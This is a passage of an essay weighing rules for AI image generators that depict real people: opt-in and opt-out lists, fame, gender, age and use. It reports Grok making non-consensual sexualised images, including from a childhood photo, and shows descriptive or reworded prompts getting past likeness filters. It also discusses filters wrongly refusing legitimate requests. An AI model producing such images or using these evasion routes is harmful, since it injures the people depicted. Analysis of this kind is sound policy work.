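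Asking people directly would be better than either default. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. The share who agreed was 42% when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose with no default. For organ donation, opting out came close to what people chose when asked. For likenesses, people's choices could easily be closer to the opt-in result. Meta could have found out by asking every account holder a yes-or-no question at their next login, so it had less excuse than OpenAI for relying on silence. OpenAI had no such way to reach the thousands of people whose faces its model had learned.

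### Who should have to act

A defender of opt-out could reply that the public's freedom to discuss powerful people justifies the picture, so silence doesn't need to mean consent. Newspapers print cartoons of politicians without asking them, and nobody thinks the politicians have silently agreed. On this view, the opt-out list is a concession to the powerful people depicted.

The default then depends on who can act with the least effort. A prime minister's staff can fill in a form once, while thousands of users could not each get an answer from the prime minister's office. A friend who wants a party picture can ask Dana in one message, but Dana can't watch every company for new features and hunt through each one's settings. So the same reasoning supports opt-out for a head of government and opt-in for a private person. Advance notice, which the law firm CMS recommends in *Meta's Muse image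 rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), would save Dana some effort, but Dana would still have to read a notice from every company.

Supporters of opt-out also argue that an opt-in rule would remove most public figures from commentary, and the research on defaults suggests they are right. Many politicians who wouldn't mind a cartoon would never get round to registering. Those who did could set terms, which would probably favour flattering pictures. Limiting opt-in to digital replicas would reduce this loss of commentary. The argument also doesn't support opt-out for Muse Image, since hardly any people with public Instagram accounts are subjects of public debate.

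But an opt-out also lets powerful people block pictures of themselves, and the politicians most likely to use it are those who most dislike being mocked. If the picture is allowed because it is commentary, it is hard to see why the prime minister's objection should stop it. An operator could refuse to let serving politicians opt out of obvious satire, but it would then have to decide who counts as a politician and what counts as satire, which is the kind of judgement Jang wanted to avoid.

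### The test requests under opt-out

Under this policy, a model would depict the sleeping prime minister and produce both versions of the billionaire's monologue until the subject objected. Both people have the means to object, so the jokes would last only as long as they tolerated them. The list of objections could at least treat the billionaire's voice and written style separately, so that blocking the audio didn't also block the text. The model would produce the King speech unless his estate objected. It would also animate the grandmother's photo, which is probably what the family wants.

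The model treats the two athletes the same until one of them opts out. It will then correctly answer the paired requests differently, though an outsider who can't see the opt-out list might mistake this for bias. The young singer's silence should count for less than an adult's, and both companies made exceptions for minors. OpenAI's block on photorealistic pictures of famous minors would have prevented her poster.

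An opt-out rule works worst when a user asks for a picture of a colleague in swimwear. The model makes the picture because the colleague, who has no reason to suspect it exists, hasn't objected, and the user already has a copy by the time anyone does.

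## Rules based on fame

An opt-in policy lets a prime minister veto political cartoons, while an opt-out policy gives a colleague shown in swimwear no protection until the picture exists. An operator could avoid both problems with a rule that treats famous and private people differently, but people disagree about which group it should protect more. US defamation law gives public figures less protection than private people, while many image generators give them more by blocking requests for anyone the model can identify.

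### The case for protecting public figures less

In 1960 The New York Times printed an advertisement by civil rights supporters that misstated several details of events in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. The US Supreme Court threw out the award in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It held that a public official who sues over criticism of his official conduct must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Otherwise, fear of being sued over honest mistakes would discourage people from criticising the government. In 1967 the Court extended this rule to public figures outside government.

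*Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974) limited the rule. A far-right magazine had falsely called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, a communist. The Court let states set an easier standard, such as negligence, for private people like Gertz. It reasoned that public figures can usually get the press to carry their reply, and that most of them chose a public role knowing it brings scrutiny.

Both reasons carry over to generated pictures. A finance minister can deny a fake photo at a press conference, but Dana would have to persuade friends and employers one at a time. The minister also has power over other people, who need to be able to discuss and mock how he uses it. It is therefore a mistake for a model to refuse to draw any politician but agree to animate any stranger.

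This argument is much stronger for a cartoon than for a convincing fake, because the actual malice rule protects people who make mistakes. Someone who generates a photo of a minister taking a bribe and presents it as real knows it is false.

### The case for protecting them more

A fake picture of a famous person can mislead millions of people, because they already recognize the person and care what he or she does. Wu and colleagues list fabricated photos of Donald Trump's arrest, of a senator in hospital, and of the politician Zohran Mamdani with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. They also note that such images often spread faster than journalists can check them, which weakens the argument that public figures can reply.

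Famous people are also the ones a model can draw from a name alone. An operator that blocks them is therefore limiting a risk that its own training created. It can do this with a list of names and face-matching software, without judging what each picture is for. US law isn't consistent on fame either. The right of publicity is usually worth most to celebrities, because advertisers will pay for their faces.

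### What the companies do

Google has the clearest written filter. Google Cloud describes its "Celebrity" category as detecting "a photorealistic representation of a celebrity". As written, the filter should allow a cartoon of a prime minister. On the same page, Google doesn't define "celebrity" or specify whether the term includes politicians.

OpenAI's position is less clear. In March 2025 it replaced what The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* calls "blanket restrictions" on public figures with the opt-out list. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* restricted some uses of anyone's likeness, famous or not, without consent. Later that month, after complaints about videos of Martin Luther King Jr., the company took the view that famous people and their relatives should have the final say over how their likeness is used, according to Bloomberg Government's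 *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025). OpenAI's September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 prohibits deepfakes of real people but gives no separate rule for famous ones.

That same month, however, a GPT-based image service refused a request explicitly because it involved a public figure. For *VISUALERASE*, a paper on removing an identity from an image model, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed photos of Taylor Swift with her face replaced by an invented one. The service's output check blocked their first attempt. When they reworded the request as face de-identification, the service blocked the input under its public-figure category.

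This suggests that OpenAI has become stricter since March 2025, but it doesn't prove there is a general ban. Swift may have opted out, and OpenAI's 2025 policy already required consent for editing a photo of any real person. The developer guide doesn't show whether there is a ban either. In it, OpenAI explains that a blocked request may come with a broad category, and gives harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence as examples. None of these covers public figures, so a developer might have to trigger a public-figure category to learn that it exists.

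xAI's written rules have depended more on use than on fame. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 prohibited pornographic depictions of people and violations of their privacy or right of publicity, whoever they were. Two later measures don't depend on fame either. According to Wu and colleagues, xAI has added an identifier to help trace abusive requests from developers' apps and has promised Canada's Privacy Commissioner annual independent audits.

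Midjourney's community guidelines have prohibited images for political campaigns, again a rule about use, but the company has also blocked images of particular leaders. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Midjourney refused to draw China's president, Xi Jinping, while allowing images of other heads of government. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, had argued that letting people in China use the tool mattered more than letting others make satire. In March 2024 the Associated Press found that Midjourney was also refusing prompts for Joe Biden and Donald Trump, ahead of that year's US election. A short list of names is easy to enforce, but whoever writes it decides which politicians users can mock.

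Tests show equally large differences between companies. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in March 2026 with prompts for 46 celebrities, along with fictional characters and company logos. For each subject, three prompts included the name and six only described the subject's appearance. Two Amazon models and one from Runway refused almost every prompt that named a celebrity or character. Three Stability AI services refused about 1% of all prompts, and three open models that the researchers ran themselves refused none.

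Prompts that described a person or thing without naming it got past most filters. Across all subjects, the models refused only 7–8% of these prompts, and 27–28% produced a recognisable result. In a sample of 56 attempts to generate the actor Daniel Craig, with and without his name, the models refused 7 and produced his likeness in 19. These likeness figures are rough because the software that judged the images was right only 68% of the time on the researchers' own test set.

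### Complaints about refusals

In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the user tong-118 asked for a fine-art exception to the limits on public figures, arguing that traditional fine art is much less likely to deceive people than a photorealistic image. Another member replied that deepfakes made it hard to draw the line. A third, signing as Mark G., said he had passed the idea to the team but couldn't promise a change.

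The request is reasonable, and Google's filter already makes a similar distinction in theory. An operator would still have to decide how realistic a painting can be, since someone could ask for an oil portrait and then photograph it to look like a press picture. It is unclear whether tong-118 was complaining about wrongful refusals or about the policy itself. Refusing to paint a senator who never objected is an error if OpenAI still uses the opt-out list, but it follows the policy if the company now blocks public figures generally.

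In the Taylor Swift case, the researchers wanted to remove her face from the picture, but a filter meant to protect her likeness stopped them. A filter that checks only whether a famous face is present will wrongly block such requests, because it doesn't account for what the user wants to do with the face.

Some companies let certain customers bypass the filter. D-ID, which makes talking-head videos, may block an image of "a famous or recognizable person", according to its page *Why was my image or text rejected by moderation*. Customers on its Advanced plan who hold the rights can ask its legal team for a manual review, and Enterprise customers can sometimes override the block. This would help a studio with a licence, but an art student is unlikely to have an Enterprise plan.

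### Who counts as famous

Written definitions of celebrity tend to be vague about difficult cases. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters, defines a celebrity face as that of an entertainer, political leader, athlete or business mogul, "or other widely recognized individuals". The definition includes influencers but sets no minimum following, and it doesn't specify who must recognise the person.

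**Local politicians.** Sullivan was a city commissioner whom few people outside Alabama would have recognised, but his office made him a public official. A town councillor's office would do the same for her, but a face filter probably won't recognise her, so it will treat her as a private person. Fame is a poor proxy here because criticism was allowed on account of officials' power.

**People who go viral against their will.** In *Gertz* the Court thought that involuntary public figures would be extremely rare. It added in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that people accused of defamation can't create their own defence by making their target famous. Lower courts have been less protective. In 2001 a Georgia appeals court considered the case of Richard Jewell, the security guard who found a bomb at the 1996 Atlanta Olympics and wrongly became a suspect. It held that his press interviews had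 made him a public figure in that controversy. A model has no such test for who counts as a public figure. It may have learned someone's face only because their most embarrassing moment became a meme before its training data was collected, and it won't have learned the face of someone who first went viral last week.

**Relatives of celebrities.** The Supreme Court decided in *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976) that Mary Alice Firestone, who was divorcing the heir to a tyre fortune, was not a public figure, even though the press followed the case and she held press conferences. A generator trained on newspaper photos might draw her anyway. A filter could also mistake a celebrity's similar-looking sibling for the celebrity and block the sibling's holiday pictures.

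**People famous in one country.** A filter built in California may not recognise a cricketer whom everyone in Sri Lanka recognises. Hoag and colleagues found similar refusal rates for subjects from East and Southeast Asia and from the West, but these figures combine celebrities with characters and logos. They also took their subjects from lists generated by an American language model, so the test left out anyone the model could not name. Political topics, as opposed to named people, have shown larger gaps. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that DALL·E 3 refused 72% of political prompts in Chinese about China and 52% in Ukrainian about Ukraine, compared with under 17% for English-speaking countries.

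Counting more people as famous doesn't solve the problem, because a longer list causes more false matches. English Wikipedia has structured biographical entries for about 190,000 people with at least a few readers. Suppose a filter stored a face for each of them and wrongly matched two strangers one time in a million, the rate assumed earlier for opt-out lists. It would block about 17% of pictures of people who weren't on the list.

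### Whom the models know

The NAMESAKES study by Alper and colleagues compares fame with what image models have memorised. It drew its subjects from those 190,000 entries and measured fame as the natural logarithm of each page's views. Choosing people at random would have produced few stars, so the researchers sampled evenly across the scale. The scale runs from the singer Shakira at 11.5 (about 99,000 views) through the comedian Hasan Minhaj at 7.0 (about 1,100) to Remo Ruffini, an Italian fashion executive, at 2.3 (10 views). Ruffini is much better known in Italy than his score suggests, another example of the one-country problem.

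The researchers wanted to detect memorised faces without needing a real photo of anyone. Face-recognition software turns each generated face into a list of 512 numbers, e, such that pictures of the same person get similar lists. For k pictures generated from one name, with average ē, the dispersion is

δ = (1/k) Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

A low δ suggests that the model has learned a face for that name. A second measure compares each name's average face with those of other names, because unfamiliar names tend to produce similar, generic faces.

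Together the two measures explained 58% of the variation in how closely the pictures resembled the real person on one Stable Diffusion model, and 33–44% on the other three models. When given a real name and a made-up one on that same Stable Diffusion model, the measures ranked the real name as more familiar 86% of the time, rising to 95% for people of above-median fame. For the least famous tenth, who still had Wikipedia pages, the result was close to chance on every model (41–56%).

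Fame alone predicted resemblance less well, as page views explained only about 13–28% of the variation. Some of the rest is measurement error. The software's scores agreed with human judgements fairly well for white faces (a correlation of 0.74) but much less for Black (0.44) and Asian (0.36) faces. Much of the remainder probably depends on how many captioned photos of each person were in the training data. The study covers open models without a company's filters, so it measures what a generator can draw, not what a commercial service would release.

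A generator can reproduce the people whose likenesses it has learned, and a filter can protect the people on its list, but neither group matches the people with the best claim to protection. A generator may be able to depict a sitcom actress who is missing from the filter's list, so her likeness gets through. A foreign minister may be on the list even though the generator hasn't learned the minister's likeness, so the refusal only blocks an image that wouldn't have resembled the minister. Someone hiding from a violent former partner has a far stronger claim than either of them, but probably neither system will recognise her name. Hoag and colleagues found a similar mismatch. The models produced recognisable results 1.7 times as often for more popular subjects as for less popular ones, but refused requests for them only 1.2 times as often.

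### What happens to private people

A filter that protects only famous people seems to leave unprotected those who can least afford a lawyer. Its defenders can reply that private people don't need the filter, because a model can't draw them from a name alone. NAMESAKES supports this reply, but only for requests that give nothing more than a name.

A filter that blocks only famous people doesn't go far enough. If a user uploads a photo of Dana to make a picture, the filter will let it through because Dana isn't famous. Someone could also harm Dana without a true likeness, by generating a stranger's mugshot, captioning it with Dana's full name and town, and sending it to a landlord who has never met Dana. So an operator that blocks famous people needs a separate rule for uploads, such as OpenAI's requirement of written consent.

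The opposite rule, modelled on defamation law, protects Dana only if the operator treats every unrecognised person as private. That assumption is safer, but it prevents users from making pictures of the town councillor, whom they have every right to criticise, until someone identifies her to the system.

### The test requests under fame rules

A rule modelled on defamation law allows the cartoon of the sleeping prime minister and both versions of the billionaire's monologue. A filter that protects famous people blocks the cartoon if it covers every depiction. If it covers only photorealistic ones, as Google's does, it allows the cartoon. Such a filter would probably block the billionaire's cloned voice, if it can recognise voices, but allow the text. King is famous enough for any filter to block a realistic video of him, but the argument for open debate about public figures would favour allowing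 it for the school lesson.

Neither version handles the young singer's poster well. A celebrity filter blocks it even if she has signed a contract, and the case for open debate doesn't apply to an advertisement. The two athletes get the same answer only if the system recognises both. If the female athlete's sport gets less coverage, a celebrity filter could block the man's picture and allow the woman's, even though no rule mentions gender.

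A fame rule must treat the colleague in swimwear and the grandmother alike, because both are unknown faces in uploaded photos. A celebrity filter therefore allows the picture the colleague would hate, while a rule that protects private people also refuses the one the family wants.

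## Rules based on gender and age

A photo of a stranger usually gives some idea of the person's age and whether they look like a man or a woman. An operator could therefore set stricter rules for images of women or children without identifying the people in them.

### The case for protecting women more

Most victims of sexualised fakes are women. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected six weeks of posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask one another for fake sexual images of real people. Through the posts and linked guides, they found 864 LoRAs, model add-ons that were each built to make sexual images of one particular person, and 98.6% of these targeted female celebrities. But 55.8% of the 24,105 fakes on the board showed people who weren't celebrities. Users no longer need a LoRA of the person they want to fake, because one ordinary photo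 is enough.

Data from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, covers ordinary people better. Around New Year 2026, X users began replying to other people's photos by asking Grok to undress them, and The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of the resulting posts contained sexualised images of women. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, examined 20,000 of Grok's images for the non-profit AI Forensics. In 53% of them, someone wore a bikini, underwear or similar clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. When a requester's profile picture or first name suggested a gender, it was male about 83% of the time. If these patterns are typical, extra caution about pictures of women prevents more abuse than the same caution about pictures of men.

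A second argument rests on convention. In many countries, a photo of a shirtless man on a beach is considered ordinary, while a similar photo of a woman counts as nudity. US law follows this convention. The federal definition of an intimate image, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 uses, includes a female nipple but not a male one. So if a user asks for the two athletes shirtless, the image of the man may be an ordinary sports picture, while publishing the fake image of the woman may be illegal. A defender of gender rules would say that the model should treat the two requests differently because the pictures mean different things.

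Cultures differ, however, on which parts of the body should be covered. In October 2026 the Guardian reporter Johana Bhuiyan asked chatbots to edit an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab. According to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab but refused to remove a dress. Google's Gemini refused at first, then uncovered the woman's hair when Bhuiyan asked it to make her look more "western". ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. ChatGPT's stated reason for treating the hijab and dress differently was that removing a dress would expose the body, whereas removing a hijab only changed a head covering. A woman who covers her hair in public may find both edits intimate. An operator that follows Western conventions about which parts of the body may be shown will protect her less than other women.

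### Grok after the January restrictions

In January 2026, X said it had taken steps to stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. A male reporter at The Verge then uploaded photos of himself and asked Grok to undress him. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that Grok complied in its own app, in its chat interface on X and on its website, which didn't require an account. It put him in bikinis, fetish gear and sexual poses, and added visible genitals he hadn't requested. Grok sometimes blurred the result but rarely refused. Despite its headline, ProPakistani's *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026) reports only that Grok had stopped undressing women "in some cases".

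The Verge's test clearly shows that the restrictions failed for one man. It is weaker evidence that Grok treated women better, because showing that would require matched photos of men and women and identical requests. Reuters ran a larger test with six male and three female reporters, who uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and told Grok that the subjects hadn't consented. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts every time. Reuters gave no separate totals for men and women, but its examples included both. Grok put a "friend's sister" in a purple bikini and similarly sexualised a male colleague whom the reporter had described as shy and self-conscious.

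Where a user made the request may have mattered as much as the subject's gender. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that by January 13–14 the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to under 10%, while Grok's website and app would still produce full nudity. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found sexualised images still on the platform. Grok may have protected men less than women for a while, but it didn't protect women reliably either. X's announced restriction covered "real people", so any gap in protection between men and women came from how the company enforced the rule.

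### Objections to a gender rule

A rule that protected only women would fail to cover a good deal of abuse. For *Grok'd*, CIR, a British research group that investigates online abuse, collected requests to Grok over one hour on January 7, 2026. It searched by keyword, so the sample doesn't represent everything users asked for. CIR classed as sexualised 98% of the 1,168 requests concerning images of women (about 1,145) and 66% of the 457 concerning images of men (about 300). Men were the targets of roughly one in five sexualised requests, close to the 19% in Bouchaud's data.

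The requests about men were more often meant to humiliate them. Users asked Grok to make men look fat or infantile, to dress them in women's clothes, or to turn them into racial caricatures. Many people treat a man in a bikini as a joke, and Masnick and Bode recall in *Grok stories* that Musk replied "perfect" when Grok put him in one. But Musk had asked for that picture himself. The reporter who requested the picture of the shy colleague told Grok that he wanted to share it around the office. Boys are also common targets of financial sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual pictures unless the victim pays. According to the FBI, the typical victim is a boy aged 14 to 17.

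A gender rule also requires the system to infer each person's gender. *How Computers See Gender* (Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Jacob Paul and Jed Brubaker, 2019) tested commercial face-analysis services on Instagram photos that people had tagged with their own gender. The services classified women who weren't trans correctly about 98% of the time, but misclassified trans men as women up to 38% of the time. They misclassified every non-binary person because they offered only two genders. Bouchaud acknowledges the same limitation in *Grok Unleashed*, but uses inferred gender only to estimate proportions across thousands of pictures. An error matters much more when a system uses the result to decide how to treat one person's photo.

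Under a rule that gives women extra protection, a trans woman loses that protection if the software classifies her as a man, even though harassers may target her because she is trans. The software may also reject a trans man's own beach photo because it classifies him as a woman. Asking the user for the subject's gender wouldn't help, since anyone who wanted the picture could lie.

Meta has faced this problem with real photos. In January 2023 its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, overturned Meta's removal of two posts in which a trans and non-binary couple posed bare-chested while raising money for surgery. The board recommended that Meta adopt nudity criteria that don't discriminate by sex or gender.

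### Would a neutral rule protect women as well?

An operator could forbid sexualised edits of any real person who hasn't agreed to them. In CIR's sample, this rule would cover the 1,145 requests targeting women that a women-only rule would cover, plus the 300 targeting men. Women would still benefit most, and the operator would not need software to guess anyone's gender. CIR found that more than half the requests used similar or repeated wording, so a filter could catch many of them from the text alone.

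Deciding what counts as sexualised is difficult. If the operator judges every chest by the convention for men, users can make topless pictures of women. If it applies the convention for women to everyone, the model can't show a male footballer swapping shirts. If it applies different standards to men and women, it brings back the gender rule.

One solution is to compare the new picture with what the person already shows in public. The operator could refuse any edit that reveals more of someone's body than the uploaded photo does, unless that person has agreed. This would protect the woman in the hijab and the colleague, whose photo presumably didn't show swimwear, but still let a fan put a new background behind a shirtless swimmer. The operator would also need to forbid sexual poses, because someone could misuse an ordinary beach photo without removing any clothing. When a user supplies only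 a name, the model would have to go by how the person usually appears in public. It could then show a male boxer shirtless if he fights that way, but not a female boxer who fights in a sports top. The results would differ because the boxers chose to show different amounts of their bodies.

Even a well-written neutral rule can be applied unequally. In 2023 Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann reported in the Guardian that Microsoft's image-analysis tool rated a photo of Mauro, bare-chested in long trousers, 22% for raciness. When he put on a bra, the score rose to 97%, although he was showing less skin. The software had apparently learned to associate women's clothing with sex.

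Rewriting the policy may not correct such a filter. *PolicyShiftGuard* tests filters on the same image under two written policies, one that allows it and one that forbids it, and gives credit only when both decisions are right. GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 out of 100 and Meta's specialised filter, Llama Guard 4, scored 1.6. A gender-neutral rule can protect women as effectively as a gender-specific one, but only if the operator checks that the filter follows it for both men and women.

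### Sexual images of minors

Consent can make a sexual image of an adult acceptable, but not one of a child. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) describes child sexual abuse material as "never consensual". A child can't foresee how such an image might affect them and is in a poor position to refuse an adult who wants one.

Parents can't supply the missing consent either, because their authority over a child exists to protect the child. The case of the actress Brooke Shields illustrates the danger of letting them. When she was ten, her mother signed a release for nude photographs of her. Shields later tried to stop the photographer from using them, but in 1983 New York's highest court held that she couldn't revoke her mother's consent.

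A model shouldn't produce a sexualised image from a childhood photo, even for the adult who was the child in it. A CIR staff member found that Grok would edit their own childhood photo to show them in a bikini, without asking for identification. The staff member had chosen to run the test, but Grok couldn't distinguish their request from the same request by a stranger. The output would also be a sexualised picture of a child no matter who asked for it, and other people could share it as one.

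Laws against sexual images of children don't always require a real victim. Mai and colleagues explain that in England and Wales, the ban on indecent images of children covers photorealistic AI output, and a separate offence covers drawings and animations that meet a somewhat different threshold. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that purely synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or depict an identifiable child. That protection is little help to someone requesting a real person's likeness, since the request is by definition about an identifiable person.

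### Ordinary pictures of minors

A ban on all depictions of minors is a separate and more disputable choice. Its supporters can point out that abusers often start from an innocent picture. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes a user who had Grok turn a child's "before-school selfie" into a bikini picture. Bouchaud found cases where teenagers asked Grok for harmless pictures of themselves, for example as a ballerina, and other users replied asking for sexual or degrading versions. A model that refused every photo of a child would have blocked all of this without interpreting the requests.

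However, the requests in these cases were recognisably sexual, so a properly enforced ban on sexualising minors would have stopped them too. The wider ban would mainly serve as a backup when that enforcement failed, and whether it is worth having depends on what else it blocks.

Rules against images of children most often affect family photos. A father who wants to remove a lamppost from a picture of his daughter's birthday party could do so in ordinary editing software. Yet according to Microsoft, OpenAI's safety measures for the gpt-image-1 model include policies intended to block uploads containing photorealistic depictions of minors. OpenAI was later less restrictive with Sora, which accepted pictures of children but applied tighter limits to what users could make from them. These limits also applied to pictures of adults who looked young.

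The declaration of consent that Sora required makes little sense for a toddler. In practice, the decision depends on whether a parent agrees, and parents can disagree. A French law of 2024 makes both parents jointly responsible for protecting a child's image and requires them to involve the child according to age and maturity. That would be a sensible model for edits more significant than removing a lamppost, such as making the child speak in a video. But a chatbot can't check any of this, so an operator that wants to allow family photos has to accept some pictures from people who aren't the parents.

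A 16-year-old singer may have a lawyer, a contract and a guardian who has read it. A real photo of her can go on a concert poster, and a generated picture of her on the same stage in the same clothes would do her no obvious extra harm. A total ban on generating real minors' likenesses protects her from strangers who want to misuse hers, but it also overrides permission that she and her guardian have given. An opt-in rule would block those strangers and respect that permission, provided the operator can verify her guardian. Such verification is expensive for one poster but routine for a record company.

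A rule about minors is ambiguous for childhood pictures of adults, because it could refer to the person's age now or their age in the picture. A woman of 40 may upload a school photo of herself at seven and ask the model to repair a tear. Her present age should count for an ordinary edit like this, because she can make her own decisions about the photo, but a sexualised edit should be judged by her age in the picture, because the result would still show a child. A filter based only on the face can detect that the picture shows a child but not that she is now an adult, so it will refuse to repair the tear if the operator has banned all images of children. The same ban would block a portrait of the user's grandmother as a little girl.

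Anne Frank was born in 1929 and died in the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp in 1945, aged 15. A ban on depicting minors would stop a history teacher from generating a picture of her writing at her desk, even though nobody born in 1929 is still a child who needs protection. There are reasons to be careful with her likeness that don't depend on her age. In January 2025 the historian Henrik Schönemann criticised an Anne Frank chatbot, from the education company SchoolAI, that avoided blaming anyone for her death. A chatbot imitating an adult victim of the Holocaust would be just as bad if it did that. The ban on sexualising minors should still cover her, because it isn't meant only to protect living children.

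Historical pictures can also contain nudity that isn't sexual. In 2016 Facebook removed Nick Ut's 1972 photograph of Phan Thi Kim Phuc, a naked nine-year-old fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, then restored it after protests. An operator might reasonably decline to animate or even colourise that picture because its filters can't reliably distinguish a documentary image from an abusive one. Refusing would be a simpler safeguard, but it would also block some legitimate history.

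### The settings companies offer developers

Companies that sell image models to software developers often let developers choose whether their apps can depict children. Google offers settings that allow images of everyone, only adults, or no people. If the developer doesn't choose a setting, the result depends on the model. Google's older Imagen models, now retired, had a similar adults-only filter, according to the company's *FirebaseAILogic Framework Reference*.

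In its documentation for OpenAI's image models, Microsoft says it blocks photorealistic images of minors by default. Developers can ask for access, and those on its Enterprise tier get it automatically. An enterprise customer has a contract and a reputation to lose, so Microsoft has some leverage over it. But a large advertising agency doesn't necessarily have a better reason to depict children than a small company that restores old photos.

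These settings apply to a whole app or request and concern only the subject's age. They don't account for whether a guardian agreed, or whether the user wants a birthday card or a swimsuit picture. The developer of a family photo app will probably have to allow images of children and then add its own rules about consent and content.

### How well an age check works

To enforce any of these rules on an uploaded photo, software must estimate the subject's age. The estimates are imprecise, so an operator that wants to exclude minors may block everyone who appears to be under 25. As an illustration, suppose the estimates are centred on the true age and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 years. For a person of age *a*, the chance of being blocked is

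P(blocked) = Φ((25 − a) / 4)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. A 17-year-old is two standard deviations below the threshold, and Φ(2) is 0.977, so about 2% of 17-year-olds pass. For a 22-year-old the value is Φ(0.75), so about 77% are blocked. The next table compares this with a threshold of 18. All its figures are illustrative.

| True age | Blocked if the threshold is 18 | Blocked if the threshold is 25 |
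|---|---|---|
| 16 | 69% | 99% |
| 17 | 60% | 98% |
| 22 | 16% | 77% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 11% |

With a threshold of 18, the software would let through 40% of 17-year-olds, so some safety margin is necessary. However, the margin also blocks most adults in their early twenties.

The assumed standard deviation of 4 years is realistic for good software. It corresponds to a mean absolute error (the average distance between the estimated and true ages) of about 3.2 years (4 × √(2/π)). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) usually reports this measure in its continuing evaluation of age-estimation programs. In results that NIST presented in 2025, five programs had mean absolute errors from 3.00 to 5.49 years. The best program in NIST's 2014 study had an error of 4.3 years. If the least accurate of the five programs also made normally distributed errors, about 12% of 17-year-olds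 would pass the under-25 check and 67% of 22-year-olds would fail it.

NIST also measures how often software wrongly clears young people in a "Challenge 25" test, which uses the same threshold. The lowest rate in the May 2026 results was 1.7%, give or take 1 percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That is close to the illustrative 2%, though NIST's mix of ages and photos differs from the example's. Two years earlier, Biometric Update reported rates from 4.7% to 35.3% for one set of photos, so the error rate depends heavily on the program. Blurry party snapshots with make-up and filters are likely to produce more errors than the official photos often used in such evaluations.

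Under the Challenge 25 policy for alcohol sales in British shops, a 22-year-old who looks too young can show a driving licence. The person in an uploaded photo usually isn't present to show ID. Any system that blocks 77% of 22-year-olds with no appeal will frustrate many users.

An age threshold can also treat men and women differently, even if the rule never mentions gender. In Bouchaud's sample, the women in Grok's images had a median apparent age of 22.5, compared with 31.5 for the men. An under-25 filter that estimated ages the same way would have blocked more than half of the women and fewer than half of the men. That side effect might be welcome for sexualised pictures, but it would clearly be discrimination for conference portraits.

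The operator can reduce these drawbacks by using the strict threshold only where a mistake would be serious. If the request is for swimwear, refusing three-quarters of 22-year-olds may be justified to stop 98% of 17-year-olds. If a user wants to remove a lamppost from a photo, the subject's age hardly matters and the system needn't estimate it.

### Who is able to consent

Unlike gender, age affects a person's ability to consent. A seven-year-old can't understand what it means to license her face. People develop that understanding gradually, not all at once at 18, and a 16-year-old singer may understand her contract better than many adults would. The law still sets a fixed age because judging each teenager's maturity would be slow and easy to manipulate. A model has even less information than a court, so it has more reason to use a fixed age for anything sexual. For a concert poster, it can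 give weight to what the singer and her guardian want.

A woman has the same power to consent as a man. Women may be more likely to be targets, which is a good reason for operators to spend more effort on testing and enforcement for pictures of women, but not a reason to doubt a woman's permission. If a female athlete wants a picture of herself in a bikini for her own website, a rule that refuses her request but allows a similar one from her male teammate takes away her choice in the name of protecting her.

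## Judging the use, with parody as the hard case

A use-based rule would treat the female athlete's bikini picture and her male teammate's alike, because it depends on how a picture is used, not who is in it. The model would check whether the content could deceive people about what someone said or did, sexualise the person, damage their reputation with a falsehood, or help sell something. Any of these would count against the request. Commenting on the person or public events would count in its favour.

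One picture can serve several of these uses, so the operator also has to decide which matters most. An advertisement can contain a joke, and a user may call a sexual picture of a senator political satire. A sensible order would be to refuse sexual content unless the person shown has agreed to it, even if the user means it as a joke, and then to require permission for advertisements. A use-based rule therefore still requires consent for some uses, but most requests can go ahead without it.

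### Depictions nobody agreed to

The best argument for judging the use is that people have always depicted one another without permission. Newspapers photograph ministers on the day they resign, historians write about people who would have objected, and comedians impersonate politicians. If they had all needed consent, the public would mostly have seen flattering portrayals.

In 2017 the actress Olivia de Havilland sued the television company FX over *Feud*, a drama in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her. De Havilland hadn't agreed to the portrayal and disliked it. A California appeals court threw out the case in 2018. It wrote that a person "does not own history", whether a film star or unknown, and held that film-makers don't need permission to portray real people.

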